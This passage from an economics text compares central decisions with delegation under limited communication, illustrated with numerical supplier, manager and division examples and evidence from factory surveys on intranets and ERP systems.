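Now suppose the supplier can report only "low cost" or "high cost". Headquarters does best by setting the dividing line at $1.50. It orders 3,500 parts for $6,500 after "low" and 2,500 parts for $5,000 after "high". A supplier whose cost is exactly $1.50 earns $1,250 from either order, so suppliers with lower costs prefer to report "low" and those with higher costs prefer "high".

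Headquarters can no longer reproduce the results of delegation, because it can't tell a supplier with a cost of $1.10 from one with a cost of $1.40. The supplier knows its exact cost, and the payment formula leads it to set its output accordingly.

| Supplier's unit cost | Parts ordered after a two-message report | Parts the supplier chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 3,500 | 3,800 |
| $1.40 | 3,500 | 3,200 |
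| $1.60 | 2,500 | 2,800 |
| $1.90 | 2,500 | 2,200 |

Headquarters earns $4,625 on average by ordering and $4,667 by delegating. With K messages, the gap is about $167/K².

In *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints*, Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2014) proved a general version of this result for several suppliers, each of whom privately knows their own cost and can send too few messages to reveal it. Any arrangement in which the center sets production does strictly worse than some arrangement in which the suppliers set their own.

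Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2012) give the full proof in a working version. It starts from an arrangement in which headquarters orders the output. Since the number of possible messages is finite, a supplier must send the same messages, and so receive the same order, over some range of costs. Headquarters would like the supplier to produce more when its cost is at the low end of that range and less when it is at the high end. It can keep all the messages and the other supplier's output unchanged, and let this supplier choose its own output under a suitable payment schedule. Such a schedule exists because an extra part is more profitable for the supplier when its cost is lower. The virtual cost already includes the profit that headquarters must leave the supplier, so that profit does not reduce the gain from better-informed production.

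In the standard example, the agent's bias shifted its choice away from the principal's ideal, and the principal could not pay the agent to choose differently. Here the supplier's self-interest affects how much headquarters pays and how many parts headquarters wants, but once headquarters has set the payment schedule, the supplier chooses exactly that quantity.

Delegation may be strictly better by only a small amount. With ten messages, the gap in the example is less than $2. If delegating had a fixed cost of $50, headquarters would still delegate to a supplier that could send no report, because the gap would then be $167. With a two-message report, it would order the parts itself.

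Delegation can also benefit headquarters without improving the use of resources, which was Hayek's concern. When headquarters delegates, it earns $42 more on average, and the supplier's average profit falls by the same amount, from $1,375 to $1,333. Their joint earnings stay at $6,000. If headquarters valued the supplier's profit as much as its own, it would want 5 − θ thousand parts, and delegation would raise their joint earnings by about $10. Headquarters gains four times as much when it cares only about its own profit because it then wants output to vary twice as much with the supplier's cost, which makes a vague report more damaging.

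With only one supplier, the payment formula makes the report unnecessary, because the supplier's output reveals its cost. This works only if the contract can cover a continuous range of outputs. In *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* (1997), Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein studied contracts that can list only a limited number of cases. If the contract in the example could list only two quantities, headquarters would offer 3,500 parts for $6,500 or 2,500 for $5,000. The supplier would choose between them just as it chose between "low" and "high", so delegation would gain nothing. A simple formula can avoid such a list, but Melumad and colleagues argue that many real contracts depend on too many measures of quality, cost and technology for one formula to cover.

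### Who should report, and when

With several suppliers, reports are useful again, because the best output for one usually depends on the others' costs. The suppliers then need to hear from each other, and the timing of their messages affects how much they can convey.

In an example from Mookherjee and Tsumagari, two suppliers work together on up to two machines. The first machine is worth 38 and the second adds 12. The first supplier's cost per machine is 0 or 10, with equal probability. The second supplier's cost is 0 with probability 1/4, 30 with probability 1/2 and 100 with probability 1/4. If everyone knew both costs, the average gain would be 12. (The example ignores incentives.)

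Each supplier can send one message with two possible values. If they report at the same time, the second supplier does best to say whether its cost is 0, and the average gain is 10. If the second supplier hears the first supplier's report before sending its own, it can adapt its report to what it hears. When the first supplier's cost is 0, one machine is worth making even if the second supplier's cost is 30, so the second supplier should say whether its cost is 100. When the first supplier's cost is 10, a second cost of 30 would bring the total to 40, more than a machine is worth, so the second supplier should say whether its cost is 0. The average gain rises to 10.5 with no more messages than before.

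The best order depends on what limits communication. Mookherjee and Tsumagari show that if the total number of bits is limited, only one supplier should report at a time, so that each can respond to what the other has just said. If delay is limited, silence wastes time, so both should report at the same time in many short rounds. For example, if each bit takes a second to send and the suppliers have ten seconds, each should send one bit per round for ten rounds. Sending all ten bits in a single message would take just as long, but neither supplier could adapt its later bits to the other's earlier ones.

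Letting suppliers hear each other also gives them more ways to cheat, since a supplier can wait for the other's message before deciding which lie to tell. Mookherjee and Tsumagari proved that headquarters can design the payments to remove this temptation without leaving the suppliers any extra profit. Headquarters therefore has no reason to keep them from talking to each other.

These results assume that writing messages takes time but reading them doesn't. Mookherjee and Tsumagari acknowledge that receiving messages may also take substantial time or effort. If headquarters had to stop and read after every bit, ten short rounds could easily take longer than one long message.

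### When a manager buys from others

Instead of contracting with each supplier itself, headquarters could hire one of them as a manager and let him contract with the other. The manager can then base decisions on his exact cost, but he can also use his position to buy too little from the other supplier. *A theory of responsibility centers* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1992) studies this trade-off when messages are limited. As Mookherjee describes the result, the gain in flexibility always outweighs the loss of control if headquarters can see how much each supplier produces or what the manager pays the other supplier. The result also requires that headquarters sign its contract with the manager before he deals with the other supplier, and that the manager be willing and able to bear risk.

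An example from Melumad and colleagues' 1997 paper shows why headquarters has to see who does the work. Headquarters needs one machine, which either the manager or another supplier can make. Suppose each one's cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and headquarters wants the one with the lower cost to make the machine.

If headquarters pays the manager a fixed amount for the machine, he makes the other supplier a single offer of half his own cost. A manager with a cost of 0.8 offers 0.4. If the other supplier's cost is 0.6, it refuses, and he makes the machine himself even though his cost is higher. A higher offer would be accepted more often, but he would pay more each time it was.

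If headquarters can see who makes the machine, it can correct this by charging the manager whenever he makes it himself. The best charge depends on his exact cost, which headquarters doesn't know. With a two-message report, it can pay him about 0.73 after "low cost" and deduct 0.25 if he makes the machine, or pay him about 0.98 after "high cost" and deduct 0.75 if he makes it. A manager with a cost of 0.8 then offers 0.775, close to the 0.8 headquarters would like.

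Headquarters can also keep the decision. The manager sends it one of two messages, and it then offers the other supplier 0.25 or 0.75. If that supplier refuses, headquarters has the manager make the machine.

| Who chooses the producer | Average amount headquarters pays |
|---|---|
| Headquarters, with exact reports | 0.667 |
| Manager, if headquarters sees who makes the machine | 0.672 |
| Headquarters, after the manager's two-message report | 0.688 |
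| Manager, if headquarters sees only the finished machine | 0.750 |

With the same two messages, delegation is better than keeping the decision if headquarters can see who made the machine, and much worse if it can't.

The charge works only if the manager can afford an occasional loss. A manager with a cost of 1 breaks even on average, but he gains 0.11 when the other supplier accepts and loses 0.77 when it refuses, which happens one time in eight. If he couldn't pay, or disliked the risk, headquarters would have to pay him more. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) offers another way to control such a manager, which is to restrict the contracts he may offer, much as a ceiling restricts a budget.

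The charge also gives the two suppliers a reason to collude. If the other supplier refuses an offer of 0.775, the manager can make the machine himself, pretend the other supplier made it, and share the 0.75 he saves with that supplier. Mookherjee warns that schemes which reward buying from others are open to this kind of fraud.

Headquarters might not need a manager to do the buying. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2008), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Communication*, found that delegating contracts can't beat central contracting if both face the same limits on communication, although delegating production still helps. They argue that the 1992 comparison implicitly allowed more communication under delegation. The machine example does the same, because the manager's offer to the other supplier is an exact number, while his report to headquarters can take only two values. A firm may still gain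 from such a manager if its suppliers can talk to each other more easily than to headquarters, as the 2012 version notes.

Mookherjee and Reichelstein showed in 1997 that when messages are unlimited, a longer chain of command can match the best central arrangement if the hierarchy suits the technology and the same conditions on visibility, timing and risk hold. Each manager combines the cost reports from below into a single figure and passes it up, and production targets come back down. Mookherjee notes that this spreads the work of processing information across the firm.

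### When outputs are joint, unmeasured or unpaid

Mookherjee and Tsumagari's result about production requires that each supplier can choose its own output. The two suppliers who work on the same machines can't do this, because there is only one quantity to choose. The principal could still let the second supplier choose it. In their example, one message is enough to reveal the first supplier's cost, so the second could choose the best number of machines every time and achieve the full gain of 12. If the first supplier had more than two possible costs, the second would know its own cost exactly but the first's only roughly, and the proof doesn't establish which of them, if either, should decide.

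The theorem assumes that the value of each output changes smoothly as the other varies, which excludes separate outputs that are too closely linked. If one plant makes engines and another makes car bodies, an extra engine without a body is worth nothing. An engine plant that adjusted its output to its exact cost would often make more or fewer engines than there are bodies.

Paying for results also requires measuring them, though not exactly. If headquarters is equally likely to count 500 parts too many or 500 too few, the payment formula gives the supplier about $63 less on average, however many parts it makes. If headquarters adds that amount to every payment, a supplier that doesn't mind risk will behave as it would with an exact count.

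A measure that the supplier can manipulate does more damage. Suppose the supplier can make defective parts for $0.90 each, and headquarters counts them as good. Under the payment formula, the supplier makes 4,200 defective parts and headquarters pays $7,190 for them. Ordering a quantity doesn't help, because the supplier would fill an order for 3,500 parts with defective ones too. Headquarters would have to inspect the parts or get them another way, and whether to order or delegate would no longer be the main issue.

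If headquarters can measure results but can't make payments depend on them, the supplier again chooses based on its own preferences over quantities. Headquarters must then choose between delegation and cheap talk, as in the standard example, and delegation is worse if the supplier's bias is large enough.

Headquarters may also be able to pay for this year's output but unable to commit to next year's terms. Delegation then exposes the supplier to losing its future profit, a problem that a two-message report largely avoids. A supplier that chooses to make 3,600 parts reveals that its cost is exactly $1.20. The following year, headquarters could order 3,800 parts and pay $4,560, just enough to cover its cost, and the supplier would lose the $2,240 profit it made in the first year. A supplier that expects this will produce less in the first year to appear less efficient, unless headquarters pays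 it more at the start. A supplier that has only said "low cost" reveals just that its cost is below $1.50, so headquarters would still have to leave it some profit.

*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2018) studies principals who can't bind themselves in this way, and treats how much the principal learns as part of the contract. Such a principal may prefer to learn less, because an agent with less to fear from revealing information needs less compensation to reveal it. The theorem that favors delegated production assumes a binding contract, so it doesn't show that delegation remains better when the principal can use what the agent does this year against it the next.

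## What the principal knows and how to tell the agent

The supplier's payment schedule rewarded output and also showed the supplier how much each extra part was worth to headquarters. Without payments, headquarters has to pass on this kind of information in some other way. The plant manager knows his machines and customers, but headquarters may know that the company is short of cash or plans to close a neighboring plant. A manager who hasn't heard this will set the wrong budget even if he wants what headquarters wants.

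### Messages in both directions

Suppose the right action is θ + ω. Only the agent knows θ, which lies between 0 and 1 as before, and only the principal knows ω, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width w. The agent can send K different reports and the principal can send J different instructions, and both are honest.

If the principal keeps the decision, she knows ω exactly and knows θ to within an interval of width 1/K, so she loses 1/(12K²). If she delegates, the agent knows θ exactly and knows ω to within an interval of width w/J. It still adds its bias, so she loses b² + w²/(12J²). She should therefore keep the decision if

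1/(12K²) < b² + w²/(12J²).

With a bias of 0.05, four possible reports and w = 1, the principal's loss is 0.0052 if she keeps the decision. If she delegates, her loss depends on how many instructions she can give the agent.

| Possible instructions (J) | Loss from delegating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no instruction) | 0.0858 | Keep |
| 2 | 0.0233 | Keep |
| 5 | 0.0058 | Keep |
| 6 | 0.0048 | Delegate |
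| 16 | 0.0028 | Delegate |

With only two instructions, she would keep the decision even if the agent were unbiased, because its remaining uncertainty about ω would cause a loss of 0.0208. When the agent is unbiased, the choice depends on whether 1/K or w/J is larger, so the party whose knowledge is harder to pass on should decide.

Instructions have a practical advantage over reports because one instruction can serve many agents. A headquarters with a hundred plants needs a separate report from each, but if it wants the same thing from all of them, it can send them one detailed instruction. J can then be large with little effort per decision, which favors delegation.

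### When neither side is candid

The principal knows that a biased agent will add b to whatever it thinks is right, so she also has a reason to understate ω in her instructions: she wants the agent to believe that ω is b lower than it is. If she is strategic too, her instructions are cheap talk, and the agent learns only which of a few intervals contains ω. The agent's own reports work as they did in the standard example, because a given report moves the action by the same amount whatever ω is.

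With a bias of 0.05 and w = 1, each side can distinguish three intervals. The principal loses 0.0159 if she keeps the decision. If she delegates, she loses 0.0184, of which 0.0159 is because the agent knows too little about ω and 0.0025 is because of its bias. When w = 1, she does better to keep the decision at every bias, whereas in the standard example she would delegate at any bias up to 0.289. If w is 0.5 and the bias is still 0.05, her loss from delegating falls to 0.0102 and she should delegate.

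In *Allocation of Decision-making Authority*, Harris and Raviv (2005) found a similar pattern in a model of a chief executive and a division manager. Each has private information about the best size of an investment, but neither tells the other everything because the manager wants a larger division. The chief executive is more likely to delegate when the manager's information matters more, and less likely when her own information matters more.

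Harris and Raviv also found that a larger bias can sometimes make the principal more willing to delegate. They explain that it makes the manager's decision less attractive to her, but it can reduce the value of what he tells her by even more if she decides herself. This can also happen in the example above. Let w be 0.8.

| Bias b | Loss from keeping the decision | Loss from delegating |
|---|---|---|
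| 0.07 | 0.0223 | 0.0231 |
| 0.083 | 0.0276 | 0.0271 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0333 |

At the first two biases, the agent reports one of three intervals and the principal can give one of two instructions. The part of the loss that depends on the bias b is 8b²/3 if she keeps the decision and 2b² if she delegates, so a larger bias favors delegation. At a bias of 0.10, the agent can distinguish only two intervals, and keeping the decision is better again. The differences are small, and this reversal happens only for some values of w. The reversal cannot happen in Dessein's model, where the principal has no information of her own.

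So far, the principal has chosen whether to delegate before learning ω. If she chooses afterward, she may choose badly. Harris and Raviv identified cases in which the chief executive would prefer to commit in advance. Kellogg Insight's *Shareholders vs. Management* describes a later model of theirs, in which shareholders with private information sometimes keep decisions even though delegating them would have raised the value of their shares.

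In the example, the agent knows how its report will change the action because the two facts are added together. Often an agent doesn't know this. If a manager reports that a machine is failing, headquarters may replace the machine if it plans to expand, or close the plant if it doesn't. *Delegation and Consultation with Contingent Information* studies cases where the principal's knowledge leaves the agent unsure how its report will change the action, and finds that the agent's expectations affect both how much it reveals and who makes the decision.

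The principal may also have to work to acquire her own knowledge. In *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (2005), company insiders get their information by doing their jobs, while outside directors have to make an effort to apply their expertise to the firm. If the directors don't make that effort, they have less reason to keep the decision.

### Wishes that are hard to put into words

Sometimes a principal can't give even a rough instruction. *Delegation as a signal* (Franaszek, 2021) models a principal and an expert who have the same aims but can't fully explain themselves to each other. Only the expert sees a project's quality, x. The principal has a personal cutoff, t, which she knows but can't express. She gains x − t by accepting the project and nothing by rejecting it, so she wants to accept if x is above t.

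In Franaszek's example, x and t are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal can find out, at a cost of 1/36, whether x is above or below 1/2. The expert sees only whether she delegates, not whether she has found this out or what she learned.

A principal with a cutoff below 1/4 accepts every project without checking its quality, and one with a cutoff above 3/4 rejects every project. The others pay to learn whether quality is above or below 1/2. Those with cutoffs between 5/12 and 7/12 accept if it is above and reject if it is below. A principal with a cutoff between 1/4 and 5/12 accepts if quality is above 1/2 but delegates if it is below, because the project might still be good enough for her. One with a cutoff between 7/12 and 3/4 rejects if quality is below 1/2 and delegates if it is above.

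Suppose the expert receives a project with a quality of 0.4. The principal must have learned that the quality was below 1/2, and she still didn't reject the project. The expert infers that her cutoff is between 1/4 and 5/12, or 1/3 on average, and accepts. If the quality is 0.6, the same reasoning puts her cutoff at 2/3 on average, and the expert rejects. By delegating, the principal in effect gives the expert an instruction about her cutoff that she could not have written down. The expert is right to accept some projects that are worse than ones it rejects, because they come from principals with different cutoffs.

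The example has another equilibrium, although Franaszek describes this one as the only one. In the other, every principal with a cutoff between 1/4 and 3/4 delegates without paying for information, and the expert accepts any project above 1/2. Nobody gains by deviating, since the principal would only learn from the information what the expert was about to do. Her average gain is 0.156, compared with 0.147 in Franaszek's equilibrium, because she doesn't pay the 1/36 for information.

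The expert's inference about the principal's cutoff is more useful when she has some rough knowledge of the project. If she learns for free whether x is above 1/2, a similar equilibrium gives her 0.164 on average, close to the 0.167 she would gain if the expert knew her cutoff exactly. But her knowledge must separate good projects from bad ones fairly sharply. Franaszek shows that when her knowledge is vaguer, the expert still revises its guess about her cutoff in the right direction, but not by enough to change its decisions.

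### Limits as short instructions

The principal can give the agent a ceiling, which is a single number, instead of instructions for every situation it might face. In the standard example, the best ceiling is 1 − b, and it binds when θ is above 1 − 2b. The ceiling equals the average of θ over that range, so it is the best single action for the principal there. Her expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, of which b²(1 − 2b) comes from values of θ where the agent chooses freely and 2b³/3 from values where the ceiling binds. At b = 1/2 the ceiling always binds, and the agent chooses 1/2 whatever θ is. The principal would have chosen the same action without a report, so she no longer gains from delegating.

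If the principal also knows ω, she can adjust the ceiling to suit it, and the agent can learn about ω from the ceiling. With a bias of 0.3, a strategic agent can't tell her anything about θ, so she loses 0.083 by deciding alone. If w is 0.5 and she honestly picks one of two ceilings according to whether ω is high or low, her loss from delegating is 0.054 + 0.5²/48, or about 0.059. A choice between two ceilings is therefore enough to make delegation better than deciding alone.

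A ceiling isn't always the best limit. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with a bias of 0.1 in which the principal's ideal action is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9. If she allows only those two actions, the agent always chooses the one she wants. Under the best ceiling, 0.9, the agent chooses 0.5 when she wants 0.4, and she loses 0.005 on average. Similarly, headquarters might do better to offer its managers two standard budgets than to let them choose any amount up to a limit.

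Jia mainly studies a principal who knows only the average of the possible facts and wants the best guarantee against every possible spread. If the average is higher than the agent's bias, she should draw a ceiling at random, tell the agent the ceiling and let it choose freely below that. A fixed ceiling gives a worse guarantee because some spread makes it perform especially badly. When the bias is larger, the ceilings should be lower on average and vary more. If she knew the spread, a random ceiling could not beat the best fixed one.

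Other short instructions fix one part of a decision or tie two parts together, as in subspace delegation. All of them require headquarters to accept what the manager chooses within the limits. In *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) study a principal who can't promise this but can rule out some actions in advance. Their example is a university that has committed to either granting tenure or dismissing the candidate, but not to following the department's recommendation.

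Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the principal rules out every action except 0.29 and 0.71. The agent recommends 0.29 for facts below 0.3 and 0.71 for facts above. After a recommendation of 0.71, she knows that the fact is 0.65 on average and would prefer to choose 0.65, but she has ruled it out, and 0.71 is better for her than 0.29. In ordinary cheap talk, her actions would be 0.05 and 0.55, and the agent would say "low" only for facts below 0.1. The agent has less reason to exaggerate when she leaves herself only actions that lean toward what it wants.

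The calculations of Kolotilin and colleagues imply these losses:

| Bias b | Cheap talk | Ruling out actions (number left) | Delegation without limits | Delegation with the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0031 (10) | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0113 (5) | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0392 (2) | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0577 (2) | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

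Ruling out actions is better for the principal than delegating without limits when the bias is above about 0.197. When the bias b is small, ruling out actions gives her a loss of about 4b²/3, compared with b² from delegation. She can't close this gap simply by keeping more actions available. If two of them are close together, she will be tempted to choose the one below the agent's recommendation, and the agent will expect this. At a bias of 0.2, she could keep three actions, but they would have to be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and she would lose 0.0433, compared with 0.04 from delegation.

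Kolotilin and colleagues let the agent send as many messages as it likes. At a bias of 0.05, the agent must be able to name ten actions. If it can send only three messages, the best three actions leave a loss of 0.0109. This is less than the 0.0159 from ordinary cheap talk but more than four times the loss from delegation, which needs no report.

The principal can also let the message determine who decides. *Message-contingent delegation* (Krähmer, 2006) studies such arrangements. In the standard example, the agent would always send whichever message gave it the decision, but it may want the principal to decide if she knows something it doesn't. Suppose the bias is 0.05, w is 0.5, and she can't give instructions. The agent can send either "low", in which case she decides, or "high", in which case the agent decides.

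When θ is below about 0.19, the agent says "low", because the principal's knowledge of ω is worth more to it than choosing the action itself. When θ is higher, the action she would choose after "low" is too far from what the agent wants, so it makes the decision itself. Her loss is 0.0195, compared with 0.0233 if she always delegated or always decided after hearing a two-message report. A three-message report would remove this advantage, since she could then keep every decision and lose only 0.0159.

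### When several decisions have to fit together

When there are several agents, each also needs to know what the others will do. If two plants make parts for the same machine, their managers can each choose a sensible design and still end up with parts that don't fit together. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that firms need a managerial hierarchy to coordinate such decisions. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, relied on committees instead. In 1923 he set up a General Technical Committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas, but left each division's manager in control.

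Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, compare the two approaches. Each of two divisions has a decision to make. A division's loss is the squared distance between its decision and its local conditions, plus δ times the squared distance between the two decisions, so δ measures the need for coordination. Each manager alone knows his division's local conditions, and he cares more about his own division than about the other. The managers communicate by cheap talk, either with each other before deciding separately or with headquarters, which cares equally about the two divisions and makes both decisions.

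Headquarters has the advantage of knowing both decisions when it makes them and taking full account of how each affects the other division. But it learns about local conditions only from the managers, who exaggerate because they expect it to compromise between them. The more coordination matters, the more headquarters compromises and the more the managers exaggerate. Their reports to each other, however, improve as coordination matters more, because each manager pays more attention to what the other is likely to do, which gives the other less reason to exaggerate.

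Alonso and colleagues' formulas give the following results when the variances of the two divisions' conditions sum to 1. The third and fourth columns show how much of this variance remains unknown after the managers report.

| Manager's weight on his own division | Need for coordination (δ) | Unknown to headquarters | Unknown to the other manager | Loss if headquarters decides | Loss if the managers decide |
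|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 2.7% | 23.4% | 0.1660 | 0.1576 |
| 100% | 1 | 10.0% | 18.2% | 0.4600 | 0.5000 |
| 60% | 1 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 0.4214 | 0.4196 |
| 60% | 4 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 0.4955 | 0.4952 |

Letting headquarters decide works better only when coordination matters a lot and the managers strongly favor their own divisions. If the weight each manager puts on his own division is between one half and 17/28 (about 61%), the managers should decide, however important coordination is. But some of the differences are tiny, and a modest fixed cost of either arrangement would outweigh them.

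If a firm based each manager's pay equally on both divisions' results, the managers' bias would disappear, and so would all these differences. But Alonso and colleagues point out that this would weaken a manager's reason to work hard for his own division.

In their model, the managers can send as many different messages as they like, so headquarters misses information only because they exaggerate. A short form has a different effect. Suppose that both managers are honest, but each can send only K messages, to headquarters or to the other manager. If they care equally about the two divisions, they should always make the decisions themselves, and the advantage is

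1/(K²(1 + 2δ)).

When headquarters makes both decisions, it can't use information that a manager leaves out of his report. If each manager makes his own decision, he can still use that information, and the only harm from leaving it out is that the other manager can't predict his choice as well. With δ = 1 and three messages each, letting the managers decide reduces the loss by 0.037.

If each manager cares only about his own division, whether the managers or headquarters should decide depends on how many messages the form allows. With δ = 1 and two messages each, the loss is 0.521 if the managers decide and 0.550 if headquarters does. With three messages each, the loss is 0.478 if the managers decide and 0.467 if headquarters does, so adding a third message makes it better for headquarters to make both decisions.

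## What firms did when communication became cheaper

Adding a third message to a form can be enough to move decisions from two plants to headquarters, so a telephone or a company network should move many more. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could decide on war and peace because his government had no quick way to hear from him. Ambassadors today seldom make major decisions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, contrast them with nurses, who can now treat many complaints that once needed a doctor. They argue that ambassadors lost decisions because communication technology made it easier to talk to the people at the top, and that nurses gained them because information technology made it easier for people lower down to find things out for themselves.

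In the standard example, a better channel shifts decisions from agents to their superiors if the agents are honest, but not if they are strategic and already have as many messages as they can credibly use.

### Learning the answer or asking for it

Bloom and colleagues start from a theory that Garicano published in 2000. Workers face problems, some common and some rare. A worker can learn to solve a problem or pass it to a manager who knows all the solutions. The firm has to train every worker who learns, while each question takes some of a manager's time. Workers should therefore learn to solve the common problems and ask about the rare ones, because this keeps the number of questions down.

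Let z be the share of problem types that a worker learns and F(z) the share of cases they cover. Training someone in every type costs a. A worker who asked about everything would take up a fraction h of a manager's time, and a manager's wage is w. Apart from the worker's own wage, each worker then costs the firm

az + h(1 − F(z))(a + w).

The first term is the worker's training. The second is the manager's time, which the firm pays for through the manager's wage and training.

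Suppose problem types become steadily less frequent as z rises, so that 1 − F(z) = (1 − z)². Let w = 1, a = 0.25 and h = 0.2. The worker should then learn the most common half of the problem types, which account for three quarters of the cases.

| | Problem types the worker learns | Cases passed to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 25% |
| Asking takes a quarter less of the manager's time | 33% | 44% |
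| Training costs a quarter less for everyone | 61% | 16% |

Cheaper communication moves decisions up and cheaper information moves them down, although nobody in the model is biased.

In the standard example, only the agent has useful knowledge, but here the worker knows which problem has come up and the manager knows how to solve it. Headquarters might therefore take over decisions after installing a network either because it now receives more information from its plants or because it can now apply its own expertise to more of them. A survey would show the same result in both cases.

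### Networks and databases in factories

In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. Bloom and colleagues matched about 1,000 of these interviews, from 950 firms in the United States and seven European countries, with a commercial database of the technology each firm used.

The interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without approval from headquarters. They also asked who really decided on hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a product, and sales and marketing. Once put on a common scale, the average of the four answers measures a plant manager's autonomy. Workers counted as autonomous if they mostly decided both how fast they worked and who did which task. About 8% of firms had autonomous workers by this definition.

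Bloom and colleagues studied three technologies. Intranets make communication cheaper, and the study identified them by the private data lines connecting a firm's sites. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems let managers look up a company's data on production, stock, orders and finance in one place. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing software lets workers on the shop floor solve more production problems themselves. The estimates below compare firms of similar size in the same country and industry, with similar shares of graduates and numbers of computers per employee.

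| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Chance that workers are autonomous | People reporting directly to the plant manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intranet | −0.19 standard deviations | −4 percentage points (not significant) | −2% (not significant) |
| ERP | +0.19 standard deviations | | |
| Design and manufacturing software | | +10 percentage points | +28% |

The result for plant managers is the most useful here, and it has the sign Garicano's theory predicts. The evidence on workers is weaker, because the intranet estimate could be due to chance and only about 3% of the sample had the design software.

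The effects are also modest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that plant managers' autonomy would fall by 0.04 standard deviations if intranets became 60% more common, a figure they take from the gap in computer equipment between the United States and Europe. They consider this substantial because cutting the share of graduates by 38% would have the same effect, but a drop this small in autonomy would be hard to notice in any one plant.

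Plant managers with ERP systems had more autonomy, which does not fit easily with the argument that better reports return decisions to the principal. An ERP system shows headquarters the plant's stock, orders and output, so headquarters should need the plant manager's judgment less. Bloom and colleagues cite a separate survey of German and Polish manufacturers, in which about three quarters of the IT managers agreed that ERP gave top management more and better information. Only about a third agreed that it helped top management pass information and directives to employees faster.

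An ERP system informs the plant manager as well as headquarters, which may reconcile these findings. In an example from Bloom and colleagues, a fire shuts down a company that supplies filters to an exhaust factory. The plant manager can use the system to look up the remaining filters, see which customers' orders are most urgent and find another supplier without calling headquarters. In the model with messages in both directions, the party whose knowledge is harder to pass on should decide. Stock levels and orders fit easily into a database, but much of what a manager knows about his machines and customers does not. An ERP system may therefore pass more information from the company to the plant manager than from him to the company.

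These comparisons don't prove that technology caused the differences, because firms choose which technology to adopt. A company that already preferred central control might have been more willing to pay for an intranet. But firms with intranets were also more likely to have ERP, so a general taste for new technology can't easily explain why the two have opposite effects.

Bloom and colleagues also looked for reasons to adopt each technology that had nothing to do with how a firm was run. SAP, the leading ERP vendor, has its headquarters in Walldorf, Germany, and firms farther away were less likely to use ERP. Intranets were less common where data lines were expensive, especially in industries that rely on them. Estimates based on these differences have the same signs as before, but they are about ten times as large for ERP and fifteen times as large for intranets. The intranet estimate implies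 that an intranet lowers a manager's autonomy by 2.8 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Because the ERP estimate uses only 165 observations and the intranet estimate is very imprecise, they support the direction of the effects but are weak evidence of their size.

### When units can talk to each other

Cheaper communication could also have the opposite effect, because it also makes it easier for plant managers to talk to each other. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) studies an organization whose members share a goal but have limited time to listen. Each member is in charge of one task and learns something about it that nobody else knows. Members can adapt to what they learn or follow a plan agreed in advance. Adapting suits a member's own task better, but the rest of the work no longer fits unless the others hear about the change.

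If the others hear about a change with probability r, the person in charge should go only a fraction

α = φ/(φ + β(n − 1)(1 − r))

of the way toward what local conditions call for. Here n is the number of tasks, φ is the importance of adapting and β is the harm from a poor fit with each of the other tasks.

Take a company with four departments and let φ and β both be 1. A department should adapt only a quarter of the way if nobody listens to it, and fully if it is certain to be heard. Suppose each hour of meetings spent on a department gives a 63% chance that the others hear about its change, if they haven't already. With two hours, the company does best to spend both on one department, which then adapts 71% of the way while the other three mostly follow the plan. With six hours, it should divide the time equally, and each department adapts 60% of the way.

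A company with little time for communication should concentrate it, because a department that others listen to can change more, and the more it changes, the more the others need to hear from it. But the gain from each extra hour eventually shrinks. In this example, a third hour spent on one department achieves less than the first hour spent on another, so a company with plenty of time should spread it across departments.

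Dessein and colleagues expect e-mail and intranets to let more people act on what they know. They cite a finding by Guadalupe, Li and Wulf that executive teams at Fortune 500 companies have almost doubled in size in recent decades, mainly because more managers of functions such as marketing have joined them. More people now have a say at the top, but plant managers may not have gained any freedom, because a new head of marketing at headquarters might well take over decisions they used to make.

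The factory survey bears on the question more directly. As Bloom and colleagues point out, if these technologies mattered mainly because they help units coordinate, both intranets and ERP should give plant managers more autonomy, but only ERP did. They also found little sign that the effects were different where coordination should be hardest: in multinationals, in firms active in several industries and in firms headquartered away from the plant.

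For investment, hiring, new products and sales, cheaper communication seems to have shifted decisions toward headquarters more than away from it. But the model of Dessein and colleagues has no hierarchy, so it describes how freely people act, not who holds the right to decide. The same intranet might lead headquarters to take back control of a plant's investment budget and also let the plant rearrange its production schedule with a neighboring plant. The survey asked about investment budgets but not production schedules.

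### Loans that depend on judgment

A bank loan officer who visits a company comes back with audited accounts, which anyone can read, and an opinion of the people who run it. Economists call the accounts hard information and the opinion soft information. If soft information is difficult to send, banks should leave more decisions to the officers who collect it, especially when those officers are far away. Agarwal and Hauswald (2010), in *Authority and Information*, found that headquarters was more likely to delegate authority to branches that were farther away. Branches with more autonomy also produced more soft information.

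*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) examines what happens to a loan officer's opinion when someone else decides on the loan. It uses the files on all 424 large companies that borrowed from a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each company, a loan officer recorded financial ratios from audited accounts and scored matters such as its managers' professionalism from 1 to 7. The officer decided on about a quarter of the loans, and the rest went to one of four higher levels.

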